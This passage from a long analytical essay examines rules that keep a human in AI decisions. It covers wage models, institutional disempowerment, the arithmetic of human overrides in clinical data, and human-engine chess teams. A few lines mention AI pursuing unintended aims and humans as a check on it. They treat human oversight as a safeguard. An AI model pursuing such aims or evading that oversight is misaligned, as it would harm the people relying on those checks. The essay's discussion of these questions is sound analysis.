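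Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technology and consider only one, the kind that creates new tasks, unambiguously good for workers. They propose nine policy directions, none of which would require keeping a human in the decision. One is to loosen occupational licensing, which California's AB 1979 uses to define which clinical tasks need a human.

Joshua Gans, one of the three economists behind the taxi example, thinks even this is mistaken. Acemoglu and colleagues are wary of tools that spread expertise because these can lower experts' pay, but Gans points out in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that education can too. When few people could read, those who could did very well, yet nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which technologies will help workers.

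Workers might even benefit if most of today's jobs disappeared. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* compares this to farming, which once employed 80% to 90% of American workers and now employs less than 2%. The comparison assumes that some valuable work will still depend on people, which is in doubt if AI improves at everything.

### A model of wages under a ban on autonomy

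Ide and Talamàs worked out how AI affects pay when it can work alone and when it can only advise, either for technical reasons or because the law forbids it to do more.

In their model, everyone has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that person can solve. Each job involves one problem of random difficulty, and solving it produces one unit of output. Workers who get stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, a "solver", but each question takes a fixed part of the solver's time, *h*, even if the solver doesn't know the answer. A worker with knowledge *z* gets stuck on a share 1 − *z* of problems, so one solver can serve 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*)) workers. For example, if each question takes half of the solver's time and the workers can solve half of their problems, one solver can serve four workers. The least knowledgeable people therefore do routine work, and the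 most knowledgeable spend their time on problems the others can't solve.

AI turns computing power into any number of agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can do jobs themselves or advise, while non-autonomous agents can only advise a human who does the job. Ide and Talamàs assume there is plenty of work and more computing power than people can use.

A collaboration-only rule would stop AI from doing jobs by itself. It would also stop a company from having AI agents handle routine cases and pass only the ones they can't solve to a person, because nobody would approve the rest. The rule differs slightly from the model's ban, because software that drafts every answer for a person to approve does more than advise.

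The table shows the pay rates the model implies, in units of output, if knowledge is spread evenly across the population, each question takes half of a solver's time, and the AI can solve 85% of problems.

| | No AI | AI can work alone | AI can only advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who can solve nothing | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Person who knows as much as the AI | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Person who can solve everything | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
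| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The least knowledgeable people gain most from the ban. With AI advice they solve 85% of their problems. AI that can't work alone has no other use, so the advice is free and each worker keeps the full 0.85 they produce. If AI can work alone, each agent could produce 0.85 by itself, so an employer has to pay that much to use it as an adviser. One agent can advise two such workers, who together produce 1.7. After the employer pays 0.85 for the AI, about 0.43 is left for each worker.

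The most knowledgeable people lose from a ban on autonomous AI because they can no longer supervise AI agents. Each agent gets stuck on 15% of its problems, so one person can help about 13 agents. Solving those problems adds 0.15 per agent, or 2.00 in total.

The ban also flattens pay. With these values, about 73% of people would work with an AI adviser and all of them would earn exactly 0.85, so knowing a little more would not raise their pay.

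The results depend on how good the AI is. If it can solve only 42.5% of problems, autonomous AI raises pay only for the most knowledgeable workers, while the least knowledgeable still do better under the ban on autonomous AI. If it can solve no more than 36%, nobody asks for its advice, so it goes unused under the ban.

Total output, however, is always higher when AI can work alone. If there is enough computing power for three agents per person, output per person is about 3.26 with autonomous AI and 0.87 under the ban, which leaves most of the computing power idle. But the owners of the computers receive 2.55 of the 3.26. Taxing and redistributing less than a tenth of their income could leave everybody at least as well paid as under the ban.

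On these numbers, a tax is much better than a collaboration-only rule. But the tax looks easy in the model because the amount of computing power is fixed, so the tax can't discourage anyone from building more. The model also leaves out politics. If Brynjolfsson is right that workers who are no longer necessary lose political power too, they may not be able to get the tax passed. Ide and Talamàs conclude only that regulators face a trade-off between output and inequality, and they leave measuring it to later research.

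Dropping some of the assumptions makes the ban look better for workers. If there is so much computing power that work runs out, everyone who knows less than an autonomous AI becomes unemployed. And if the AI can solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people also lose from its arrival.

### Keeping people in charge of institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry about bargaining power beyond wages to society as a whole. Governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. People could lose their influence permanently without any AI system seizing power. Keeping a human in every decision would preserve some of the institutions' dependence on people.

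Huq argues more concretely that the state can use its power only so often when each use takes an official's time, and that software removes this limit. If an officer must approve every drone strike, for instance, an army can't suddenly order thousands of them. Requiring approval has this benefit even if the officer judges no better than the software.

But a person can approve individual cases without being in charge. A Nevada referee signs rulings for the agency that employs them and has no say over its goals. Thousands of such employees could approve every decision while the institution drifted away from what the public wants. Huq doubts that individual rights can correct an imbalance of power and would rather break up concentrations of power directly. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself calls for much broader measures, including international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

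Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes that developers keep improving AI as a tool but not build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A collaboration-only rule, by contrast, would allow companies to build such systems as long as a person approved the systems' actions.

The forecast may also be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, observes that accounts like these assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who noticed the loss might vote, strike or legislate against it, as the unions and lawmakers behind California's recent acts already have.

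### What the rule costs the people it covers

If software decides more accurately alone than with a human, requiring a human exposes patients and defendants to extra mistakes. It seems unfair to make them bear those mistakes to protect values they may not share, so the law shouldn't require a human. In the invented insurance example, the requirement caused five extra wrong answers per hundred claims. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) warns against assuming that a human and an AI perform well together just because someone calls the AI a teammate.

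Defenders of the rule can reply that "more accurate" may mean less than it seems, because software learns to predict something its developers can measure, such as arrests, which may be a poor stand-in for crime. Huq gives the example of software that evaluates teachers, whose contributions nobody can measure well. This reply is strong when nobody can check the answer afterwards, but not in a case like Flint's, where a crew can dig up the pipe and look.

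The rule also works only where a professional is available. Spence wants to use AI to bring key services to people with little access to them, and mentions the 5.5 billion people in developing countries. A law that forbids software to diagnose without a doctor doesn't help a village that has no doctor. Some people might prefer the software even if they could see a professional. Huq notes that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

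Letting software serve such people without a human could, however, make human attention a luxury. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a situation in which well-off people keep human lawyers, and a select few get human review on online platforms, while everybody else gets automated approximations. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a public agency replaces its staff with software, but not a good reason to refuse software to people who never had the service. A rule could allow AI to work without a human only where no professional is available, but a company might then qualify by not hiring one.

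Another objection is that a human reviewer can make people feel safer than they are. The public trusts a process more if somebody checks it. If that person lacks the time or authority to disagree, the trust is misplaced, and the organisation may feel less pressure to test its software. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* makes the related complaint that Article 22 of the GDPR in effect mandates a human in the loop but gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review.

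A legislature can write a better rule, as Colorado did with a definition that requires training, authority and attention to the primary evidence. But a review that meets this definition takes time. Nevada would save two hours and 55 minutes per ruling only if its referees did not reconsider the evidence, so a state that adopts the better rule gives up much of the time savings it wanted from the software.

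### Which arguments survive a better machine

If software made fewer mistakes than any human working alone or with it, the case for requiring a human would depend on reasons other than improving accuracy.

| Reason to require a human | Must the human improve accuracy? | What might serve instead |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must answer for the decision | No | Liability for the organisation, though this gives no explanation |
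| People have a claim to a human judge | No, except to correct mistakes like the one in Taylor's case | A right to contest the decision |
| A human catches errors that every copy repeats | Yes | Regular audits |
| A human stops AI with unintended aims | Not on average, but the human must recognise the dangerous cases | Independent monitoring, or not building such systems |
| Jobs, wages and bargaining power | No | Taxes and training |
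| People keep control of institutions | No | Limits on concentrated power |

Catching repeated errors is the only reason in the table that fails outright, because on this supposition the human adds more errors than they remove. It is less clear whether the argument about unintended aims fails. Software could be right far more often than any person and still do something disastrous on rare occasions. A person who recognised only those occasions would be worth keeping, but knowing who is better on average doesn't tell us whether a person could recognise them.

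*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), citing earlier research, gives another reason to leave decisions with people even after AI has become more accurate. People who no longer make the decisions have less reason to put effort into their judgment, so an employer who wants that effort may resist delegating to the AI. This reason holds only as long as somebody will need that judgment, for example when the software fails or a kind of case arises that nobody anticipated.

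Meanwhile, two of the objections to the rule get stronger as the machine improves. The human's involvement harms patients more, and the rule denies people without a doctor a more useful tool. The worry about false assurance doesn't change much, because it is about whether the reviewer has enough time and authority.

It also matters who benefits from requiring a human. The patient who gets an explanation or a hearing also bears the extra mistakes, so the law could let the patient choose, much as the GDPR lets people consent to an automated decision. But letting patients choose would undermine a rule meant to protect jobs or control of institutions, because those benefits go mostly to other people and many patients would choose the more accurate software. Defenders of such a rule have to tell patients to accept worse decisions for everybody else's sake. Letting criminal defendants choose raises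 a further problem, because a judge's mistake in releasing one of them can harm a victim who had no choice.

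## When can a person improve the decisions of a machine that is better on average?

A physician who makes four times as many mistakes as the software can still improve its decisions by disagreeing with it on the right cases. Theorists have worked out when this happens, mostly for decisions with two possible answers, one of them correct. Approving or refusing a back scan is such a decision if the insurer's policy determines which answer is correct.

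If there are only two possible answers and the physician and the software disagree, exactly one of them is right. Each override therefore either corrects a mistake or adds one, so overriding raises accuracy only if the physician is right in more than half of the overrides. The physician's accuracy on the other files doesn't affect this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software gets 95% of files right and the physician 80%, and that their errors are independent, so the physician is equally likely to err whether or not the software does. In 1,000 files, only the software is right on 190, only the physician is right on 40, and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on 230 files, or 23%, and the software is right in about 83% of those.

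If the physician always defers, accuracy is 95%. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that deferring is an easy way for people to do better than they would unaided. If the physician overrides a random quarter of the disagreements, perhaps to show independence, accuracy falls to 91.25%, because only about one override in six is right. A physician who always knew when to override would reach 99%, missing only the 10 files that both get wrong.

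### How often doctors' overrides are right

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves in general that a human-AI team beats both the human alone and the AI alone if and only if more than half of the human's overrides of the AI are right. The proof assumes that the AI is better on average and that the final answer can differ from the AI's only where the human's own first answer did.

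They also counted overrides in seven clinical datasets. In each, doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. An override was a case where a doctor disagreed with the AI and kept the original diagnosis.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
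| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

Doctors working with the AI outperformed either one alone in three of the seven studies, and in all three the doctors were already slightly better than the AI. Where the AI was better, the doctors' overrides were wrong more often than right. The evidence is limited because the researchers simulated the AI in five of the studies.

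Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts from the four studies where the AI was better suggest that doctors lost accuracy mainly by holding on to their own mistakes. Doctors who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer about 86% of the time, and those who were wrong when the AI was right kept theirs about two-thirds of the time. Asking doctors to commit to an answer first may have encouraged this.

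### Knowing which cases to take

The physician needs a way to tell good overrides from bad ones. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a good override in the 1950s. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can safely overrule it.

Few cases are that clear, but a physician may know that some kinds of file are easy for them. Suppose the physician is 99% right on a recognisable tenth of the files and the software is 95% right on every kind. If the physician decides that tenth and the software the rest, accuracy is 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 95% = 95.4%. The gain is only 0.4 percentage points, a tenth of the gap between 99% and 95%. If the software is 98% right, the gain falls to 0.1 points. At 99% there is no gain, and above 99% letting the physician decide those files lowers accuracy.

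The physician in this example helps by leaving the other nine-tenths of the files to the software. A collaboration-only rule would still require the physician to decide those files, even though the physician would be most accurate by always agreeing with the software.

### Weighing two opinions

One could try to combine two opinions instead of choosing between them. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) shows how best to combine yes-or-no opinions from people of different ability. If the voters err independently and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is a weighted majority vote, in which someone who is right with probability *p* gets a weight proportional to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

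The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds that the voter is right. Odds from independent voters multiply, so their logarithms can be added as votes. Using natural logarithms, software that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 and a weight of 2.94. A physician who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 and a weight of 1.39.

With only two voters, the one with more weight wins every disagreement, however small the difference in weight, so the physician's vote never changes the outcome. If nobody knows how sure the physician or the machine is about a particular case, the one that is better on average should therefore always decide.

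With a third voter, a majority vote can be more accurate than the best voter alone. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) describes three voters who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The most accurate voter should decide alone. But if the weakest improves from 55% to 65%, a simple majority vote becomes the best rule.

By the same arithmetic, three physicians who are each 80% right and all disagree with the software have combined odds of 64 to 1 against the software's 19 to 1, so they should overrule it. A group that follows this rule would be right about 96.8% of the time. Two physicians have combined odds of only 16 to 1, so they should not overrule it. If the software is 99% right, overruling it takes four physicians. The method needs several physicians for a small gain in accuracy, and it assumes that physicians who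 trained in the same way make unrelated mistakes.

### Why stating confidence isn't enough

The weights can also change from one file to the next with each party's confidence. On a file where the physician is 99% likely to be right, their weight is 4.60 and they outvote the software. A formula might therefore seem able to make the decision as long as each party states its confidence honestly.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that combining a person's judgment with a machine's isn't guaranteed to help, even if both are calibrated. Calibrated means, for example, that each is right on 95% of the files on which it is 95% sure. The theorem covers any fixed rule that uses only the two stated probabilities. Unless such a rule essentially always follows the same party, in some situations it does worse than the less accurate of the two.

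In the example of the recognisable tenth, the physician can also lower accuracy. Suppose the software reports 95% confidence on every file, which is correct on average, but it is always right on the physician's special tenth and right 94.4% of the time on the rest. If the physician, who is 99% sure and 99% right, takes the special tenth, overall accuracy falls from 95% to 94.9%, even though both confidence levels matched average accuracy. The earlier gain depended on knowing that the software was only 95% right on those particular files.

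The one exception is when a calibrated party is completely certain. It is then always right, so the other can safely defer to it. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide and having the other override only obvious mistakes. A physician working with better software would then approve nearly all of its decisions.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that combining opinions usually fails. A physician can also read the file, which the rules in the theorem can't. An insurer could record how the physician and the software did on the same files and learn where each is stronger. That requires finding out the right answer later, which is easier for a missed fracture than for a refused scan.

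### Mistakes that both parties make

The examples so far have mostly used independent errors. In practice, some files are hard for both physicians and software, and software that learned from physicians' past decisions may have learned their mistakes too. The table keeps the software's accuracy at 95% and the physician's at 80%, and changes only how many files they both get wrong.

| Files both get wrong | Files they disagree on | Software right when they disagree | Accuracy with perfect overriding |
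|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 80% | 100% |
| 1% (independent errors) | 23% | 83% | 99% |
| 3% | 19% | 89% | 97% |
| 5% | 15% | 100% | 95% |

In the last row the physician is no less accurate than in the first, but misses everything the software misses, so even perfect judgment about when to override the software adds nothing.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how far human and machine errors overlap. In the study, 145 people and several image classifiers labeled 4,800 distorted pictures of things such as bears and ovens. The correlation between a person and a classifier was about 0.4, against about 0.7 between two people or between two classifiers. A person and a classifier therefore often made a better pair than two people or two classifiers, but only if their accuracy was fairly similar. Even if human and machine errors had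 been unrelated, a large enough difference in accuracy would have removed this advantage.

Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs with other pairs, not with a single classifier, so their band isn't quite the one a lawmaker would need. They also found that confidence ratings helped. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 67% of the time without ratings, 70% with the person's ratings, and 75% with both the person's and the classifier's.

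A statistical model, trained on the person's and the machine's answers to other pictures, combined their two answers. The person supplied a label and a rating but didn't make the final decision. A hospital that worked this way would need a human for every case, yet it would break a collaboration-only rule.

Newer AI models may share more errors with people. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Some of the correlation must come from unforeseeable events, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

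Byun and Wilder studied a person who doesn't know how good the AI is, only that its forecasts have at least some connection with the truth. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's or tend to go in the opposite direction, a cautious rule for using the AI is guaranteed to improve on the person's own forecasts. If the errors go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only if the AI is good enough, and the person poor enough, to make up for the overlap. They tried prompts that told the model to disagree or to look for what others had missed, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the errors go in opposite directions. Even when the guarantee holds, the person using the AI may not do better than the AI alone.

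### What only the human knows

The strongest theoretical reason to keep a person in the decision is that the person has information the software lacks. For example, a patient may have told the physician by phone that one leg has gone numb, and this isn't in the records yet.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the world contains many small pieces of evidence, and the human sees some and the AI others. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. A person who combined their own evidence with the AI's perfectly would never do worse with the AI than without it. They would also beat the AI alone, however good it became, as long as they had some evidence it lacked.

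Two independent opinions that agree can be much stronger evidence than either one alone. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and raises a flag, the probability that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both examine the patient independently and both raise a flag, the probability is 83.1%. A hospital that treats patients only when this probability is above 50% would not treat anyone on a single flag, but would treat patients flagged by both.

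People tend to treat an AI's advice as independent evidence when it isn't. A doctor sees a shadow on an X-ray, the AI flags the same shadow, and the doctor counts it as two signs of disease. If the doctor does this consistently, an AI above a certain level of ability will always do better alone.

How precise an AI's evidence must be before the AI does better alone than a doctor using it depends on how much of that evidence the doctor already has. Suppose the doctor's evidence is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. If a quarter of the AI's evidence duplicates the doctor's, the AI does better alone once its evidence is about 2.6 times as precise as the doctor's. If half of it does, 1.4 times is enough. Above three-quarters, the doctor with the AI never beats both the doctor alone and the AI alone. These figures assume normally distributed errors and a penalty that grows with the square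 of the mistake, so they are only illustrative.

Amin and colleagues conclude that training people, or designing software to point out what they have missed, would delay the point at which the AI does better alone. But the doctor could also type in evidence the software lacks, such as that the leg is numb, and let the software decide. The hospital would still need a person to examine the patient, but accuracy alone would give no reason for that person to make the decision.

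### Dividing the work

People and software could also split the cases between them. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) sorts cases into types and compares how good the human and the AI are on each. It assumes that the team's error on any type lies between the human's and the AI's, and proves that the team can't beat both if one of them is at least as good on every type. The team also can't beat both if the human's opinion gets the same weight on every type, so simply averaging the two opinions won't work.

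In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease on a scale from 0 to 5. Errors are measured in grades, and the two types of patient are equally common.

| | Doctor's error | AI's error | Weight on the doctor | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Second type | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The team beats the AI because the doctor has more influence where the AI is weak. For the team to do better, the covariance between the doctor's weight and the AI's extra error (its error minus the doctor's) must exceed the gap between their average errors multiplied by the doctor's average weight. Here the covariance is 0.175 and the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the types differ less but the weights and average errors stay the same, the covariance falls to 0.1 and the team's error is 0.53, slightly worse than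 the AI's.

The second group of patients is worse off with the team, which is off by 0.46 grades, than with their doctors alone, who were off by 0.35. Donahue and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a team that beats the AI always does worse than the doctor alone on at least one type of patient. If every type gained, the AI would have to be better than the doctor on every type, and then the team couldn't beat the AI. If the types match race or income, a team that is better on average could make things worse for a group that doctors had served well.

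The clearest way to divide the work is to give each case entirely to whichever party is better at it. Computer scientists call this learning to defer, and an AI system built this way decides most cases itself and passes the rest to a person. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best arrangement can be computationally infeasible. A collaboration-only rule would forbid even a good arrangement, because the AI would decide most cases alone.

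The rule does permit dividing the steps within a case. The software can find the missing week of physiotherapy while the physician judges whether it matters. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, recommend a similar division, in which people set the goals and settle conflicts between values while the AI checks for inconsistencies. Neither party overrides the other, because only one of them does each step. But the division helps only while the person is better at some step, so progress in AI could end this benefit too.

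### When people disagree about what counts as a mistake

The override condition treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose wrongly refusing a scan is five times as bad as wrongly approving one. Overturning a refusal is then worthwhile if the physician has more than a one in six chance of being right. In the first example, the physician was right in about 17% of disagreements, just above that threshold. If the same figure holds for refusals, the physician should overturn every refusal they disagree with, even though this lowers the number of correct decisions. This is a fairly good argument for the American state laws that require a human for refusals and leave approvals to the software.

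The calculation depends on how much worse a refusal is, and insurers and patients will give different answers. Nitzan and Paroush assumed voters with "identical objectives", and no theorem about accuracy can settle who is right when objectives differ. If the physician approves the scan after five weeks of physiotherapy because the sixth would be pointless, an insurer that goes by the text of its policy records a wrong override, but the patient's own doctor would call it a correction.

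Many tasks also have more than two possible answers, or no fixed list of answers. A doctor and an AI that propose different diagnoses can both be wrong, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a team may choose an answer that neither of them first proposed. The simple arithmetic of overrides misses that benefit. That arithmetic is even harder to apply to writing a brief or planning a treatment, where several answers may be good.

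Some decisions, such as how many years a burglar should spend in prison, may have no correct answer. Shapley and Grofman suggest defining the correct choice in such cases as the one that a majority of an infinitely large group would make. By that standard, a judge who shows unusual mercy has made an error, and software that predicts the usual sentence would rarely make one. Anyone who thinks the mercy might have been right has to reject the standard, and then there is no accuracy score to show that the software is better.

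## What happened to human-computer teams in chess and Go?

Chess games have undisputed results, so they avoid the problem with accuracy scores for prison sentences. Since 1998, players have been testing whether a person can add anything to a strong chess program, or engine. They call a human who chooses moves with an engine a centaur. The most useful tournaments pitted centaurs against engines playing without human help. A collaboration-only rule would have banned those engines, so the results give a rough idea of how much such a rule would have lowered the quality of play.

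### Two amateurs with three computers

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which each player could use a PC running chess software. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at fast chess without computers a month earlier, but in León they drew 3–3. In a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, Kasparov wrote that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

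The match had only six games, and Hartston (1998), in the newspaper column *Chess*, called it "rather pointless". In 1999 Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format, and The Independent remarked that Anand was much more comfortable with computers than Karpov. The two matches show that software changes who wins, but they don't show whether a human with software beats the software alone, because neither included an engine playing by itself.

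The first large test of that came in 2005, when the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored an online "freestyle" tournament. Entrants could use any help, including engines, books and grandmasters, or let an engine play by itself. PAL was also developing Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine that many people considered the strongest in the world. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), a 16-processor Hydra playing without human involvement came 24th of 43, and a 32-processor version with a human intervening came 16th.

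An entry called ZackS won the Freestyle Chess Tournament. ZackS was two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, using three ordinary computers. Their American Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength, were 1685 and about 1400, which is club level. In the final they beat a grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that some onlookers suspected Kasparov of secretly helping them, which he denied.

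Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer alone, and could also beat a strong human with a machine and a worse process. People have quoted this conclusion ever since in discussions of AI at work.

The tournament supports only part of this lesson. ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws. One of the two Hydra entries had human help and still failed, and its team blamed a version they had installed two days earlier and not fully tested. Cramton and Stephen were weak only at chess without a computer. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server, so he was probably one of the more experienced entrants at computer-assisted chess.

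Skill at running a machine is therefore different from skill at the task it performs. For example, the best diagnostician may not be the best person to supervise diagnostic software. This is a problem for rules that reserve a decision for licensed professionals, since a licence mostly certifies how well someone works unaided.

### What the human did

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each winner then explored different lines, and when one found a strong continuation, they compared the engines' evaluations of it, mainly Shredder's and Fritz's. They knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged.

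They also studied their opponents. In the decisive game of the final, they chose an opening that Dobrov didn't usually face and that Stephen had practised in hundreds of games. Dobrov began spending two or three minutes on each move, so they concluded he was unprepared, and they used the time they saved on harder positions later. At move 23, nearly every engine ranked a small pawn move first. They moved the queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They won, though that doesn't prove they were right to override the engines.

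A human with a hunch can also save an engine a great deal of searching by pointing it to a promising move. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives an example from a later tournament. Black had a winning queen check, but the engines rated the position as a draw, and the player trusted them and settled for an equal endgame. Without human help, the engine Houdini needed 80 minutes on a home computer to find even a slight advantage in the check. When someone entered the check and the obvious moves that followed, another engine, Stockfish, found the winning sacrifice in about half a minute.

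Human help took time, though. The people on a human-computer team had to think, discuss and enter each move by hand, while an engine playing alone could keep calculating during the opponent's turn. One Czech team in 2006 had four players and six computers and was in constant danger of running out of time.

### The organisers lengthen the clock

The second freestyle tournament, in 2006, gave each player 45 minutes plus five seconds a move, less than in 2005. According to ChessBase's *Before the 3rd PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament on June 16-18*, the engine Rybka, playing without human help, won the main round with 7.5 points out of 8. The eventual champion was Zorchamp, the sponsor of the Hydra project, who this time played by working with the machine instead of relying on it completely. Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, came second with the help of another international master and a grandmaster.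 A copy of Rybka playing unassisted came third.

The organisers then gave players 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Nickel explained in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that this would let humans "play a more constructive role". In the next tournament, about 30 engines played unaided and none reached the final, according to ChessBase.

Even so, unaided engines remained competitive. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first among 112 entrants in the main round (Nickel 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It came sixth in the final, which Rajlich and his wife Iweta won (Nickel 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Human-computer teams did better when they had time to think, and the organisers could give them more of it. An insurer that hired reviewers to save time would have little reason to give them more.

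Tournament results depend on luck as well as skill, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan examined the moves themselves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) he used Stockfish to analyse 850 performances from the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. A performance was one entrant's moves in an event, or in a ten-game stretch of a longer match.

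He measured how often the players chose the move Stockfish rated best. Freestyle teams gave 85 of the top 100 performances, compared with the roughly 50 expected if teams and lone computers had been equally good at this. He also measured average error, meaning how much value each move lost according to Stockfish, and on this measure the freestyle teams did slightly worse than the computers.

The first result measures agreement with Stockfish, which isn't the same as playing well. A team that compares several engines and plays the move most of them choose will tend to agree with another engine, even if the human adds no chess judgment. The second result is probably unfair to the teams, because the best computer performances came mainly from test matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had 45 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 5 to 30 seconds a move.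 Regan's study suggests the teams were about as good as the best computers of that period, and perhaps somewhat better given their shorter time limits.

### Forty rating points in 2014

The last PAL tournament was in 2008. Engines were much stronger by the 2014 Freestyle Battle, in which 30 invited players each played all the others for a $20,000 prize fund. In each round, entrants could play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. Sixteen always played as centaurs and nine mostly did. Nickel, who directed the tournament, counted the results between centaurs and lone engines after 18 of the 29 rounds.

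| | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs playing White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 64.8% |
| Centaurs playing Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44.0% |
| All 96 games | 24 | 59 | 13 | 55.7% |

Counting a draw as half a point, the centaurs led 53.5 to 42.5. Their 55.7% share of the points corresponds to an Elo rating advantage of 400 × log₁₀(0.557 / 0.443), or about 40 points. This is a small advantage, since a 400-point lead means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores. With only 96 games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +84, so it's just possible that the centaurs had no advantage.

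White moves first and usually does better, and the centaurs had White in 54 of the 96 games. If they had kept their average score with each colour but played White and Black equally often, their advantage would have been about 31 points. Nickel thought they gained mainly by exploiting advantages from the opening, and that their superiority almost vanished without such an advantage.

Alvin Alcala, who finished second, showed how this worked by using knowledge about an opponent that wasn't on the board. In *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014), a newspaper profile, he describes preparing for an opponent who let an engine play automatically. Another centaur had already beaten that engine in the French Defence, an opening with blocked pawns that engines handled badly. Alcala steered the game into the same structure, the engine played into it, and he slowly prepared an attack that the engine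 didn't detect.

The lead also depended on which engine the centaurs faced. A private engine from Abu Dhabi, running on machines with 16 or 20 processor cores, won four games against them, lost four and drew 22. All of the centaurs' net advantage came from the other 66 games. Centaurs could use several computers and engines, so the 40 points measure a person with several machines against one machine. The results can't be used to separate the human's contribution from that of the extra software.

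Humans also lost games for their teams through clumsiness. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists games that players lost by releasing the mouse over the wrong square or typing the wrong move. One mistaken input allowed checkmate in a position that should have been a draw. Engine bugs caused other accidents. After correcting for such accidents, Molina no longer found a big gap between the top two players and the third. The winning team, Intagrand, had four members and scored 20.5 points out of 29, a point more than Alcala (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014).

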